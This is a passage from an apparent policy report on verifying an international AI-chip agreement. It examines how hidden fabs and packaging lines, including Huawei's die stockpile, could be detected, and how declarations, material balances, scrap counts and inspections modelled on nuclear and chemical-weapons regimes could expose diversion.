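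The judgements about fabs also depend on what counts as a frontier chip. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes 7-nanometre-class chips with older lithography machines, so tracking EUV machines would not reveal another fab of that kind. Its chips would be weaker but still useful. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's newest accelerator, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

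Scher and Thiergart warn against assuming that a state could only do what cost-conscious companies do now. The violator they imagine may spend billions of dollars on evasion. Such a state could run a very small fab at a high cost per chip, though it would still need at least one of every type of machine and the engineers to run them.

### Three places to put the line

By the earlier estimates, a state packaging 100,000 two-chip accelerators a year would need about 520 interposer wafers a month, a few hundred square metres of cleanroom and 0.7 to 2.9 megawatts of power. If it had no logic dies, it would also need a fab. The table compares a new fab, a new packaging plant and a packaging line inside a known industrial site.

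| | New fab | New packaging plant | Line inside a known site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | About two years, with a tall frame and deep foundations | Up to two years, with a less distinctive frame | None |
| Power | About 200 MW at commercial scale | About 100 MW for a large plant, 1–3 MW for a small one | 1–3 MW within a much larger load |
| Tool purchases | Lithography machines from very few suppliers | Bonding and thinning machines that many firms buy | The same machines, sold to a regular customer |
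| Deliveries | Blank wafers, gases and acids | Logic dies, memory and substrates | Logic dies, memory and substrates among ordinary supplies |
| People who know the purpose | Thousands | Hundreds to thousands | Perhaps a few hundred |
| Where observers fail | Working out which chips it makes | Telling it from other factories | Noticing any change |

A new fab would still have almost all its signatures if it were undeclared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists three ways to find one: satellites to spot construction, monitoring of suppliers' sales, and challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspect site to settle doubts. A state would have trouble hiding a commercial-scale fab from all three. It would probably do better to admit that the building was a fab and lie about what it made, for instance by declaring an older generation of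 chips.

A large new packaging plant is also easy to see, but its owner could more plausibly pass it off as something else, such as a display factory or a plant that packages phone chips. The owner would also never have to order a lithography machine from ASML. Wasil and colleagues point out that financial intelligence works poorly for purchases that have legitimate uses, and almost every packaging tool has a legitimate use.

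A small packaging plant might not attract attention. Koopmanschap and Barten found that cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A site that draws about 1 megawatt can use air-cooled chillers, like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. Koopmanschap and Barten also describe an image classifier that Joshua Clymer built to find data centres. It found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are thin evidence, but a classifier that could find half of such small sites would miss four in a row only about 6% of the time. A packaging line for 100,000 accelerators a year would fall in the same power range.

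An undeclared line inside a known site may produce nothing new to detect from outside. An extra 2 megawatts at a plant that already draws 100 is a 2% rise, which a hot week could also cause. The site would already have chemicals, lorries and staff. An underground hall would require some digging, and Scher and Thiergart note that intelligence agencies already have geophysical methods for detecting underground construction, though these might not show what the hall was for.

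An observer looking for a line inside a known site therefore has only three kinds of evidence: records of tool purchases, records of deliveries, and accounts from people who know about the line. All three also exist in the other two cases, but there the observer can use a satellite image to decide where to start.

### Splitting the work between two sites

A state running a hidden packaging line could split the process across sites, much as TSMC has left the on-substrate stage of some CoWoS work to ASE and SPIL.

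The chip-on-wafer site would receive interposers, logic dies and memory stacks, while the package substrates would go to the on-substrate site along with the half-finished assemblies. An observer with delivery records from only one site would therefore see either loose memory stacks or substrates, but not the combination that points to accelerators. The on-substrate work could take place openly at an ordinary packaging company, because server processors go through similar steps. An older fab could supply the interposers.

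Transport between the sites would be easy to overlook. If the assemblies travelled as whole wafers, a month's 520 wafers would fill 21 carriers, about one van load. But someone would have to pack, ship and log them, and workers at both sites might wonder what they were for. An inspector who found half-finished assemblies at either site would also know that another site existed.

Splitting the work may not lower the risk of discovery, because the state then has two sites to protect. Suppose a combined plant had a 40% chance of discovery and each of two separate sites had a 25% chance. If the two sites' chances were independent, observers would have a 1 − 0.75², or 44%, chance of finding at least one. The split would reduce the total risk only if each site's chance fell below about 23%. A chance that low seems most plausible for the on-substrate site, which observers could find without recognising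 its purpose.

### Huawei's stock of dies

Hidden packaging is most useful to a state that has more logic dies than outsiders know about. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, provides an example. In 2025, CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* relayed claims from unnamed government officials that TSMC had made more than 2 million logic dies for Huawei's shell companies, in violation of American export controls, and that all of these dies had reached Huawei.

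Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator uses two of these dies, so 2 million dies would be enough for a million accelerators. CSIS's industry sources said that about 75% survived packaging, which leaves 750,000. The fabs that made the dies are among the best known in the world, but satellite images of them would not have shown who the customer was.

Outside estimates of the stock have grown. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) referred to thousands of wafers. Each die measures about 665 square millimetres, according to Epoch AI, so a wafer holds about 80 by the formula used earlier. The officials' figure of 2 million dies would then take at least 25,000 wafers, or about 36,000 if 70% of the dies worked. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis, the firm that published *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, put the stock at more than 2.9 million dies. The additional 900,000 dies would make about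 340,000 working accelerators. If Huawei had declared only 2 million dies under an agreement, outsiders would have had trouble proving that the rest existed.

The stock would be easy to store. Two million working dies, kept as uncut wafers, would fill about 1,430 carriers, which would occupy roughly 70 square metres if stacked four high. Packaging all of them within two years would take about 2,600 interposer wafers a month, assuming each accelerator needed a three-reticle interposer. At the earlier ratios, the line would need 800 to 1,700 square metres of cleanroom and 3.5 to 14.5 megawatts. It would be a substantial factory, but would fit in a small part of the display plant that became AP8.

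Most of this stock has probably gone. SemiAnalysis expected it to run out within nine months, and in its 2026 analysis Epoch AI treats the last of it as used up this year. Shipment figures alone cannot confirm this. The Decoder reports SemiAnalysis's estimates of 507,000 Ascend accelerators in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. These would have used 1.3 million dies at one die each with no losses, or 3.5 million at two dies each with a quarter lost in packaging. SMIC also supplied some of the dies, so on these numbers Huawei could have had more than a million TSMC dies left, or none. An observer would need to know the product mix to narrow the range.

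Dies are also of little use without memory. Despite the stockpile described earlier, Epoch AI considered HBM Huawei's main bottleneck by 2026. A hidden packaging line would therefore not increase Huawei's output today unless it came with a hidden supply of memory.

Chipmakers can get round the shortage by doing without HBM. About half of the 1.5 million accelerators that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 are the 950PR version, which probably uses slower, more ordinary memory. A plant that packaged such chips would receive no HBM stacks, so an observer would lose one of the best clues in the delivery records.

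Detecting the finished accelerators once they are running is not a dependable substitute for finding the line that packaged them. A cluster of 100,000 in one place would draw enough power to attract attention, but Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could train a model on several smaller clusters at once. They estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, so a state could spread 100,000 of them over 20 sites, each below the size that satellites reliably detect.

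### What outsiders learned in Shenzhen

The best public example of outsiders investigating sensitive chip plants comes from Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen near Huawei's headquarters. In May 2025 the Financial Times reported that Huawei was behind three semiconductor sites there. Summaries of the investigation in several outlets show which facts came from images and which came from people.

According to heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*, satellite images from Planet Labs show a huge complex that had been under construction since 2022. The Asia Business Daily's *Building an 'AI Supply Chain' in Shenzhen with Equipment, Design, and Production* says that the newspaper compared images from 2022 and April 2025. The images therefore established the buildings' location, size and speed of construction. They also showed that the three sites shared a distinctive style,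 which suggests but does not prove a connection.

The link to Huawei came from other evidence, which OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei’s advanced chip production line in China* attributes to people familiar with the matter and to visits near the sites. Two of the three plants formally belong to other companies, SiCarrier and SwaySure. TrendForce notes that SiCarrier grew out of a Huawei laboratory.

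The three plants also appear to do different work. Heise online describes Huawei's own plant as a maker of 7-nanometre chips for phones and AI accelerators. SwaySure makes DRAM, and SiCarrier mainly builds chipmaking equipment. Three buildings in the same style may thus house a logic fab, a memory fab and an equipment maker, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that an analyst could have told them apart by their roofs. A fourth building with a packaging line inside might have looked similar.

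It is unclear even whether Huawei's plant is running. Heise online says that it has started operating, while OODA Loop describes a production line that is still being built. Nobody had hidden the buildings, which were easy to find, and rumours that Huawei was involved in five chip plants had circulated since 2023. But learning who controlled the buildings took sources and site visits.

#### A bridge between two fabs

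An operator can also hide activity at a known site by sharing it with a neighbouring one. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC fabs joined by a wafer bridge, an automatic overhead track like those that link the phases of Fab 18. They argue that the two buildings are a single fab for production purposes, but American regulators treated them separately. One made advanced logic and was on the US Entity List, which restricts sales of equipment to named organisations. The other was officially limited to older processes and could import many tools that the first could not.

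Patel and colleagues believe that the fabs share wafers or tools, but they offer no record of a transfer. They also argue for tighter export controls, and no other account of the bridge confirms theirs. An analyst can still see the bridge itself in an overhead image, but not what travels across it.

They found similar pairs elsewhere. Pengjin High-Tech, an unlisted start-up, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced logic. An unlisted fab in Shenzhen stood next to one of SMIC's. A company could also have tools delivered to a warehouse and move them later, so even a correct delivery record might not show where the tools ended up.

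A bridge would be particularly useful for hiding packaging, because a declared fab could use it to send logic wafers to an undeclared packaging line next door without a lorry, a public road or a customs form. An observer would then have no shipments to detect, and shipments are among the few signatures of a line inside a known site.

Procurement data reveal something about operations of this size, because their total spending is hard to hide even when shell companies make the purchases. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei's network of fabs, whose goals they say include advanced packaging as well as logic and memory, would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. A packaging line for 100,000 accelerators a year would cost far less, and its orders could go unnoticed among those of ordinary packagers.

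### Combining weak signals

An observer rarely has to rely on one method. If several methods work independently, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

P = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the chance that method i succeeds, and the product is the chance that all of them fail. The table applies the formula to the three cases over five years. Success means identifying the plant's purpose, which is harder than noticing the building. The whistleblower row uses the earlier illustrative rate of one report per 10,000 employees a year, with 2,300 staff in a large plant and 300 on a hidden line. The other chances are guesses.

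| Method | New fab | New packaging plant | Line inside a known site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 50% | 20% | 2% |
| Tool purchases | 80% | 30% | 20% |
| Utility records | 30% | 20% | 5% |
| Whistleblowers | 68% | 68% | 14% |
| At least one succeeds | 98% | 86% | 36% |

Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining several weak methods because the combination can be strong. They specify that the methods must be independent. The formula gives too high an answer when the methods tend to fail together.

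A good cover story can make several checks fail for the same reason. If the hidden line sits in a plant that openly packages phone chips, the phone business explains the bonding machines, the copper in the wastewater, the power use and the job advertisements. An observer who believes that explanation will miss the hidden line on all four checks.

Suppose four methods each succeed 30% of the time on average. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Now suppose the cover story holds half the time, and each method succeeds 5% of the time when it holds and 55% of the time when it fails. Each method's average is still 30%, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 19% when the story holds and 96% when it fails, for an average of 57%. If the four methods always succeeded or failed together, the combined chance would be 30%, the same as for one method.

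Reports can also be correlated. Heise online, OODA Loop, TrendForce and The Asia Business Daily all describe Huawei's plants in Guanlan, but they draw on a single Financial Times investigation. An analyst who counted them as four confirmations would be far too confident. Likewise, The Decoder's figures for Huawei's dies come from SemiAnalysis, so they are not independent confirmation of SemiAnalysis's figures.

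Some correlation between detection methods helps the observer, because one detection can lead to another. A whistleblower's report can prompt an analyst to order a sharp thermal image, and the image can lead a government to request an inspection. But if there is no report, the analyst won't order the image.

### Searching 10,000 buildings

Without a tip, an observer would have to screen many buildings. Suppose a region has 10,000 large industrial buildings, one of which contains a hidden packaging plant. Suppose also that an automatic classifier has a 95% chance of flagging the real plant and wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings.

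- expected correct alerts: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95
- expected false alarms: 9,999 × 0.01 = about 100
- chance that a given alert is right: 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 99.99) = 0.94%

More than 99 of every 100 alerts from the classifier would be wrong. It would still be useful, because it would cut the list from 10,000 buildings to about 100. But it would miss the plant 5% of the time, and the observer would not know when that had happened.

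The assumed accuracy is also generous. Clymer's classifier missed every small data centre in its sample, and the cement-plant classifier described earlier reached 90.6% accuracy on factories with extremely hot kilns. A packaging line inside a known site might show nothing that a classifier could detect.

A second test would shorten the list further. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, about one of the 100 false alarms would remain, and an alert that passed both tests would be right 47% of the time. The errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because many of the false alarms would be display factories and ordinary packaging plants, which could trigger the second test for the same reasons as the first. If half of the false alarms passed the second test, a remaining alert would have less than a 2% chance of being right.

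Inspectors could check the remaining buildings, but Baker reports that the INF Treaty, START I and New START allowed only 10 to 28 inspections a year. At 28 a year, checking about 100 alerts would take more than three and a half years. Those treaties also covered only declared sites, and a state would probably accept fewer visits to undeclared ones.

If a good tip narrowed the search to 20 buildings, the same classifier would produce an average of only 0.19 false alarms, and an alert would be correct 83% of the time, because there would be far fewer buildings to misidentify.

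### How inspectors learned of secret nuclear sites

Nuclear verification has followed much the same pattern. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Under its standard agreements, inspectors mainly visit facilities the state has declared. Baker found no known case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a declared facility under these agreements.

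The record on undeclared facilities is much worse. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while under the standard agreements, which were not enough for the IAEA to detect them. Baker points out that negotiators had not designed the agreements to find secret facilities. Good inspections at declared plants may be part of the reason, since a state that expects them has a reason to cheat somewhere else. An agreement that closely monitored known packaging plants could also push cheating to undeclared ones.

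Baker identifies four states where the IAEA investigated sites that turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA learned of the sites mainly or entirely through tips from intelligence agencies. The tip about Syria's reactor came only after Israel had bombed it. In Iraq, inspectors had special powers from the UN Security Council after the Gulf War. The IAEA's ordinary procedures were not the main reason for the investigation in any of the four states.

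After Iraq came close to building a weapon, governments strengthened the system with Additional Protocols, which give inspectors wider access. Baker knows of no major failure under the new rules, but they have hardly been tested. The main exception is Iran, where inspectors sampled three undeclared sites and found processed uranium at all of them. At least some of those visits also followed tips from other governments.

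Even with wider access, the IAEA often cannot rule out hidden activity quickly. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether undeclared material or activities existed in 60 of the 132 states with Additional Protocols in force. Most of those states had probably done nothing wrong. An inspectorate for packaging plants could face a similar backlog.

Once inspectors had a location, ordinary records were often useful. Syria said a suspicious material was for shielding radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed it as a material for filtering acid. Iran said there had been no activity at a particular site during a certain period, but commercial satellite images showed activity. In both cases, inspectors had a specific claim to check. Inspectors could disprove a false account of a packaging plant's products in the same way if shipping records showed deliveries of memory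 stacks.

The comparison with nuclear sites is too optimistic about how easily inspectors could identify a packaging line. Uranium particles can remain after a nuclear facility closes, and a state has few innocent reasons to run one in secret. A packaging line leaves copper, silicon dust and resin, which many other electronics factories also produce. An inspector who entered the right building would still need to establish which chips it had packaged. Baker's record includes only the programmes that became public, so the share of secret sites that escaped detection could be higher than it suggests.

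North Korea is a more hopeful precedent. When IAEA inspections began there, inspectors checked the state's own accounts and found that it had processed more plutonium than it had declared, even though they did not yet have access to every suspect site. A similar check on dies would compare the number that left the fabs with the number that became accelerators. A large gap would be a reason to look for a hidden stock or packaging line.

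## What each plant would declare and how it could be checked

Inspectors noticed North Korea's understatement because the state had submitted accounts that they could compare with physical evidence. To check chip production in the same way, governments would need declarations detailed enough for inspectors to disprove if they were false. Inspectors could rarely disprove a declaration that gave only a plant's address and general purpose, even by visiting the plant.

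### Contents of a declaration

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have each state register the location, type and quantity of its large clusters of AI chips, and update the register at least every 90 days. It leaves the equivalent details for factories to a future annex. Nuclear safeguards offer a template. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, states fill in a standard questionnaire about each nuclear facility, covering its layout, the flow of nuclear material and the accounting procedures. They give preliminary information as soon as they decide to build a facility, and submit an update for each planned change that matters to inspectors. The IAEA uses the answers to draw up an "essential equipment list" of the machines and structures that determine what the facility can do.

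The table adapts this template to the three kinds of chip plant.

| Item | Logic fab | CoWoS-class plant | Stacking plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Site boundary, buildings and bridges to neighbours | The same, plus any outside site that does part of the work | The same, plus the fabs that supply its wafers |
| Floor plan | Cleanrooms, sub-fab, wafer stores | Interposer line, bonding rooms, memory store, scrap store | Thinning, stacking and test areas, stores |
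| Installed tools | Lithography, etching and deposition machines | Bonding, grinding, plating and test machines, and any lithography | Bonding, grinding and test machines, and any via-etching tools |
| Capacity | Wafers a month for each process generation | Interposer wafers and packages a month | Stacks a month for each number of layers |
| Products | Mask sets in use and chip sizes | Package designs, with the number of logic chips and stacks | Memory generation and number of layers |
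| Inputs | Blank wafers, masks | Logic dies, memory stacks, interposers, substrates | DRAM wafers, base dies |
| Outputs | Wafers and working dies of each product | Finished packages, with serial numbers | Finished stacks, with serial numbers |
| Scrap | Broken wafers, failed dies | Failed packages and parts | Failed stacks, leftover DRAM chips and base dies |
| Planned changes | New processes, tools or buildings | New products, tools or buildings | New bonding methods, tools or buildings |

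The product entry has to be specific. An entry of "processors" would cover both phone chips and accelerators, but a package listed as having two very large logic chips and eight memory stacks is almost certainly an accelerator or a closely related product.

### Methods for checking each item

The ratings below are judgements about what each method could establish at a plant whose location is already known.

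| Item | Imagery | Utility data | Site visit | Continuous monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Yes | Partly | Yes | Unnecessary |
| Floor plan | Outline only | No | Yes | Later building work |
| Installed tools | No | Large additions only | Yes | Arrivals and removals |
| Capacity | Rough limit | Rough limit | Estimate from tool counts | Yes, over time |
| Products | No | No | Samples from one day | Yes |
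| Inputs | No | No | Stock on one day | Yes |
| Outputs | No | Large changes only | Stock on one day | Yes |
| Scrap | No | No | Yes, if the plant keeps it | Yes |
| Planned changes | New buildings | New connections | Yes | Yes |

The methods work much the same way at all three plants, except that utility data for a stacking plant may be useless if the plant shares a meter with a memory fab.

Remote methods are best at confirming that a plant has stopped. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Toward Nuclear Disarmament* (2021) notes that inspectors can verify a shutdown much more easily than they can verify a plant's throughput. But a packaging plant that cut its power and kept its bonding machines could restart. The IAEA counts a facility as decommissioned only after the operator has removed the essential equipment or made it unusable.

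During a visit, inspectors can compare the floor plan with the building to look for secret rooms, as Baker suggests for fabs. They can also count tools. The illustrative plant described below makes 16,000 packages a month, each with ten chips or stacks to place. If a bonding machine takes 20 seconds per placement and runs 80% of the time, it can make about 104,000 placements a month, so the plant needs only two machines. One undeclared machine could bond the parts for another 10,000 packages a month. Inspectors should ask about any spare machine, although plants also keep spares for maintenance and growth.

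Products, inputs and outputs need continuous monitoring because they change daily. For fabs, Baker suggests putting instruments on the production machines or their power supplies, and also monitoring the plant's purchases and everything that enters or leaves. The same instruments could count placements on a bonding machine. A cheaper method is to have the plant log each delivery promptly and hold the goods for a minimum period, so the operator can't claim that the goods inspectors ask to see have just left. Baker proposes this rule for data centres and chip stores, following a similar IAEA practice.

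### Material balance at a packaging plant

Nuclear inspectors check a plant's accounts with a material balance. They add receipts to the opening stock, subtract everything that left, and compare the result with the stock they find. The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* gives the equation as

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

where MUF is the material unaccounted for, PB is the opening stock, X is the sum of increases, Y is the sum of decreases and PE is the closing stock. At a packaging plant, X would be deliveries, and Y would be shipments plus destroyed scrap.

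Suppose a plant starts 1,000 interposer wafers a month, gets 16 packages from each, and has a yield of 95%:

- packages started: 1,000 × 16 = 16,000
- good packages: 16,000 × 0.95 = 15,200
- failed packages: 800
- HBM stacks used, at eight per package: 16,000 × 8 = 128,000

An inspector who knows the number of wafers but not the exact yield can't tell how many packages worked. If the yield is uncertain by one percentage point, the plant could divert 160 packages a month, or 1,920 a year, without the inspector noticing. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require states to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s. Even if each diverted accelerator were only as powerful as an H100, a year's diversion would be 120 times that limit. After five years, the plant could have diverted 9,600 accelerators, just below the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect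 satellites to detect a data centre reliably.

The gap grows as the industry grows. TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of 2025 is estimated at about 70,000 wafers a month. At 16 packages per wafer, that is 13.4 million packages a year, and one percentage point is 134,000 packages.

Packages and memory stacks are items, so inspectors can aim for an exact count. At an "item" facility, every unit stays intact and identifiable, and the balance should be exactly zero. "Bulk" facilities handle powders, liquids and gases that inspectors must weigh or measure. When the IAEA closes the balance at these facilities, it expects an uncertainty of about 0.3% for a uranium fuel factory and 1% for a plant that separates plutonium. An uncertainty of 0.3% across TSMC's capacity would leave about 40,000 packages a year in doubt.

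The next table shows how an exact count could expose a diversion. The plant's yield is 95%, but the operator secretly ships 160 good packages, records them as failures and reports a yield of 94%. The opening stock and deliveries are illustrative, and the number of unfinished packages is the same at the start and end of the month.

| HBM stacks in one month | Operator's books | Inspectors' count |
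|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Deliveries | 130,000 | 130,000 |
| Shipped in declared packages | −120,320 | −120,320 |
| In failed packages | −7,680 | −6,400 |
| Expected closing stock | 42,000 | 43,280 |
| Actual closing stock | 42,000 | 42,000 |
| Missing | 0 | 1,280 |

The operator's books balance, so the inspectors find the discrepancy only by counting the scrap, which contains 800 packages instead of the declared 960. The missing 1,280 stacks are enough for the 160 diverted packages.

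Unfinished packages complicate the count. If a package spends three weeks in the plant, about 11,000 are in progress at any time, and a 1.5% error in counting them would be as large as the monthly diversion. That error can't keep growing, because each package eventually leaves the line as a good unit or as scrap, but a false yield adds 160 packages to the gap every month. Inspectors should add up the discrepancies over many months, as the IAEA does with its cumulative balance.

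### Counting and destroying scrap

If every failed package is counted, the counting error applies to 800 units a month instead of 16,000. A count accurate to 1% would be off by up to eight packages a month, or 96 a year, one-twentieth of the original 1,920. At 4%, the uncertainty the IAEA expects for stores of nuclear scrap, the error would be up to 384 a year.

An operator could try to fill the gap with dummies made from faulty dies and dead memory, so inspectors would also have to test some of the scrap. Baker gives a formula for the number of items to examine:

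n = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − M/N)

Here p is the desired chance of finding at least one fake, M is the number of fakes and N is the total number of items. If 160 of 960 packages are dummies, testing 13 chosen at random gives a 90% chance of finding at least one.

A more cautious operator might divert only 16 packages a month. The same test would then have about a 23% chance of finding a dummy in any one month, but a 95% chance over a year. By then the operator would have diverted at most 192 packages. These figures assume that inspectors always recognise a dummy when they test one. X-ray images, electrical tests and serial numbers on the memory stacks would help them do so, provided the stack maker kept honest records.

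Destroying failed packages matters because they may still be useful. A plant might reject a package because one of its eight memory stacks is faulty, but a state short of accelerators could run it with the other seven. Technicians might also remove good memory for use elsewhere. Scher and colleagues' draft would treat broken AI chips as working ones until officials certify their destruction, and would ban the resale of salvaged parts without permission. At packaging plants, this rule would require a locked scrap store and supervised crushing or shredding. Baker adds that inspectors could instead have scrap stored until it is obsolete, but that would leave a growing stock that someone could steal.

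The balance also has to include parts that never reach a package, such as memory stacks that the packaging plant rejects on arrival and sends back. That plant should record these returns as shipments, and the stacking plant should record them as receipts. Otherwise, the packaging plant could claim to have returned missing stacks as easily as it could claim to have scrapped them.

### Why fab output is harder to count

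A finished CoWoS package is a single unit about the size of a drinks coaster. An inspector can see its memory stacks before the plant fits a lid, and can count them with X-rays afterwards. The package can carry a serial number that stays on it all the way to the data centre.

Inspectors can easily count the wafers a fab ships, but a wafer may hold dozens of accelerator dies or hundreds of phone chips. They could tell these apart by recording which masks the lithography machines use. Wasil and colleagues suggest sampling chips partway through production to check for required control features. Inspectors could use the same samples to check whether a wafer matches its declared design.

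Yield is the harder problem. Chipmakers guard it because it reveals what each working chip costs them. The illustrative packaging plant would need 32,000 logic dies a month for two-chip accelerators, or about 730 logic wafers at the 70% yield assumed earlier, which gives 44 working dies per wafer. If inspectors knew only that the yield was between 60 and 70%, they would be unsure whether nearly 4,600 of those dies existed, enough for some 2,300 accelerators. That is 14 times as many accelerators as a one-point uncertainty in packaging yield would leave in doubt.

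The comparison depends on inspectors knowing the packaging yield more precisely than the logic yield. If the logic yield were uncertain by one percentage point, the gap would be about 230 accelerators, not much more than the packaging plant's 160. Sharing test results would therefore remove much of a fab's disadvantage. Fabs already test each die and record the result on an electronic wafer map, which the packaging plant uses to select dies. Inspectors could retest a few dies and check that the plant destroyed the failed ones.

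Baker estimates that inspections would disrupt little of the economy, assuming inspectors can verify a fab's output without interrupting production. He warns that the cost could be much higher if they can't.

Inspectors could check a stacking plant by closely counting base dies and finished stacks, since every stack has exactly one base die. A month's supply for the illustrative plant is 128,000 stacks, which are far easier to count than the roughly 1.5 million DRAM chips they contain if each has 12 layers. Inspectors could use the DRAM wafers as a rougher check.

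### Where the nuclear and chemical precedents fit

The nuclear precedent fits packaging well in how it treats items, but less well in other ways. Uranium can be identified anywhere by its physical properties, but the copper and silicon in a package don't show whether the agreement permits its design. Nuclear plants also change slowly, whereas TSMC expected to move more than 200 machines a month into AP8, so an equipment list would have been out of date within days. While a plant is still being equipped, a running log of deliveries would be more useful than a list that the state revises every few months.

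The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the best precedent for factories whose business is mostly lawful. Its rules for civilian industry are more relevant to chip plants than the 97 former weapons factories that states have declared under it, which Scher and colleagues cite. The convention sorts chemicals into schedules by their danger and their ordinary uses. Phosgene, for example, was used as a chemical weapon but is now used to make plastics, and states must declare plants that make more than 30 tonnes of it a year. Inspectors can visit some of these plants to confirm that their activities match the declarations. An agreement on chips could likewise put accelerator packaging in the strictest category and the packaging of phone chips in a lighter one.

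The convention's thresholds are a poor fit for packaging plants. Phosgene producers can report their output in broad bands, such as 30 to 200 tonnes. A declaration that the illustrative packaging plant produced between 3,000 and 20,000 packages a month would be almost useless. Chips are also harder to define than phosgene, which has a fixed formula. Chip designers change their products every year and could design around a rule that counted memory stacks or chip area. The schedules for chips would therefore need frequent revision, and states could dispute each revision.

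### Protecting trade secrets

Inspectors who could close a material balance would also learn the plant's yields and how much each customer buys, which competitors want to know. Outsiders now have to rely on claims like the one on an unsigned web page, *The Machine Behind AI's Advanced Packaging*, that Nvidia reserved more than 60% of CoWoS capacity for 2025 and 2026. Packaging methods are valuable too. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach* describes how AMD licensed basic packaging processes to the Chinese company Tongfu and left the licence agreement out of its filing with American securities regulators.

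*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) calls the underlying problem the transparency-security tradeoff, because the openness that proves compliance may also make a state less secure. A Taiwanese packaging plant would have reason to fear Chinese inspectors, and a Chinese plant would have reason to fear American ones. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) recommends neutral verification bodies and privacy-preserving ways to share data. A neutral body could see a plant's exact yield and tell governments only whether the accounts balanced. But rival states would have to trust the body's staff, and a state that wanted to cheat could try to recruit one of them.

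Inspectors may not need regular access to the most sensitive rooms. Under IAEA rules, a state can ask for a separate accounting area around a commercially sensitive step. At a packaging plant, inspectors could treat the bonding room this way. They would count the wafers, dies and stacks that entered, and the assemblies and scrap that came out, without seeing the machine settings. They would still need to look inside occasionally to check for a second exit or a store of extra parts.

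Other records could stay private until inspectors needed them. A plant might deposit an encrypted copy of each day's log and release the keys only for days that inspectors picked at random. The plant could not change a log after depositing it, but someone would still have to check that the original entries were true.

*Toward Nuclear Disarmament* describes two ways to limit what inspectors see. In managed access, the host covers or removes sensitive items that are irrelevant to the inspection. In a virtual inspection, the host carries a camera while inspectors watch from elsewhere. The host must prove that the video is live and comes from the right place, for instance by filming a pattern that only the inspectors know in advance. Virtual inspections could work for supervising the destruction of scrap, but they are less suitable for finding hidden rooms because the host controls where the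 camera goes.

#### Guarding the gates

A state could also keep inspectors outside the plant and let them check everything that enters or leaves. The main precedent is the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. According to the Federal Foreign Office, each side could station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile factories for up to 13 years. The inspectors measured, weighed and X-rayed traffic. The inspections cost about half as much as the IAEA's budget at the time.

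Chips are much easier to smuggle than missiles. If a finished package measures 75 by 75 by 5 millimetres, 160 of them take up 4.5 litres and would fit in a rucksack. Gate inspectors would probably have to search people as well as lorries, and the IAEA avoids searching people.

The accounts could compensate for weak searches. The Federal Foreign Office gives the example of a large uranium enrichment plant that normally ships about four cylinders of reactor fuel material in two weeks. If the operator secretly made enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon, inspectors might miss the small container used to remove it, but about 60% of one expected cylinder would be missing. At a packaging plant, inspectors might miss a rucksack leaving the plant but still notice that 1,280 memory stacks were recorded going in and not coming out.

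Monitoring is easier to build in than to add later. The Federal Foreign Office considers it extremely difficult, and sometimes impossible, to fit nuclear safeguards to existing plants that separate plutonium. Packaging plants contain less hidden pipework, so adding monitoring later should be less difficult, but a single scrap exit and camera mounts would still be cheaper to include in a new building. The sites at Chiayi, Cheongju and Indiana are still under construction.

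### Inspecting a suspected site

Declarations cover only what a state admits to, so an agreement would also need to let its parties demand challenge inspections of undeclared buildings. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows these inspections at 12 hours' notice, unless three-quarters of the members of its executive council vote against the request. The host can use managed access and can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the site. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

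In the total of 120 hours, or five days, an operator could remove every memory stack and package from a small line, and probably many of the machines. *Toward Nuclear Disarmament* suggests satellites could confirm that no large trucks leave a site before inspectors arrive, but a car could carry the stock. Inspectors at a suspected packaging line should therefore expect to find ordinary tools and no accelerators. They would have to examine carriers shaped for particular packages, recipes stored in the bonding machines, and purchase records. Interviews could also help, because staff with an agreed cover story might contradict one another on details.

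A state could also refuse entry. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that an agreement could define refusal itself as a violation, and that other states could presume the worst, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. This would discourage stalling, but it could encourage frivolous requests from rivals who wanted to see inside the factory. Limiting the number of requests or using a neutral inspection team would reduce that risk.

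### Packaging as the main inspection point

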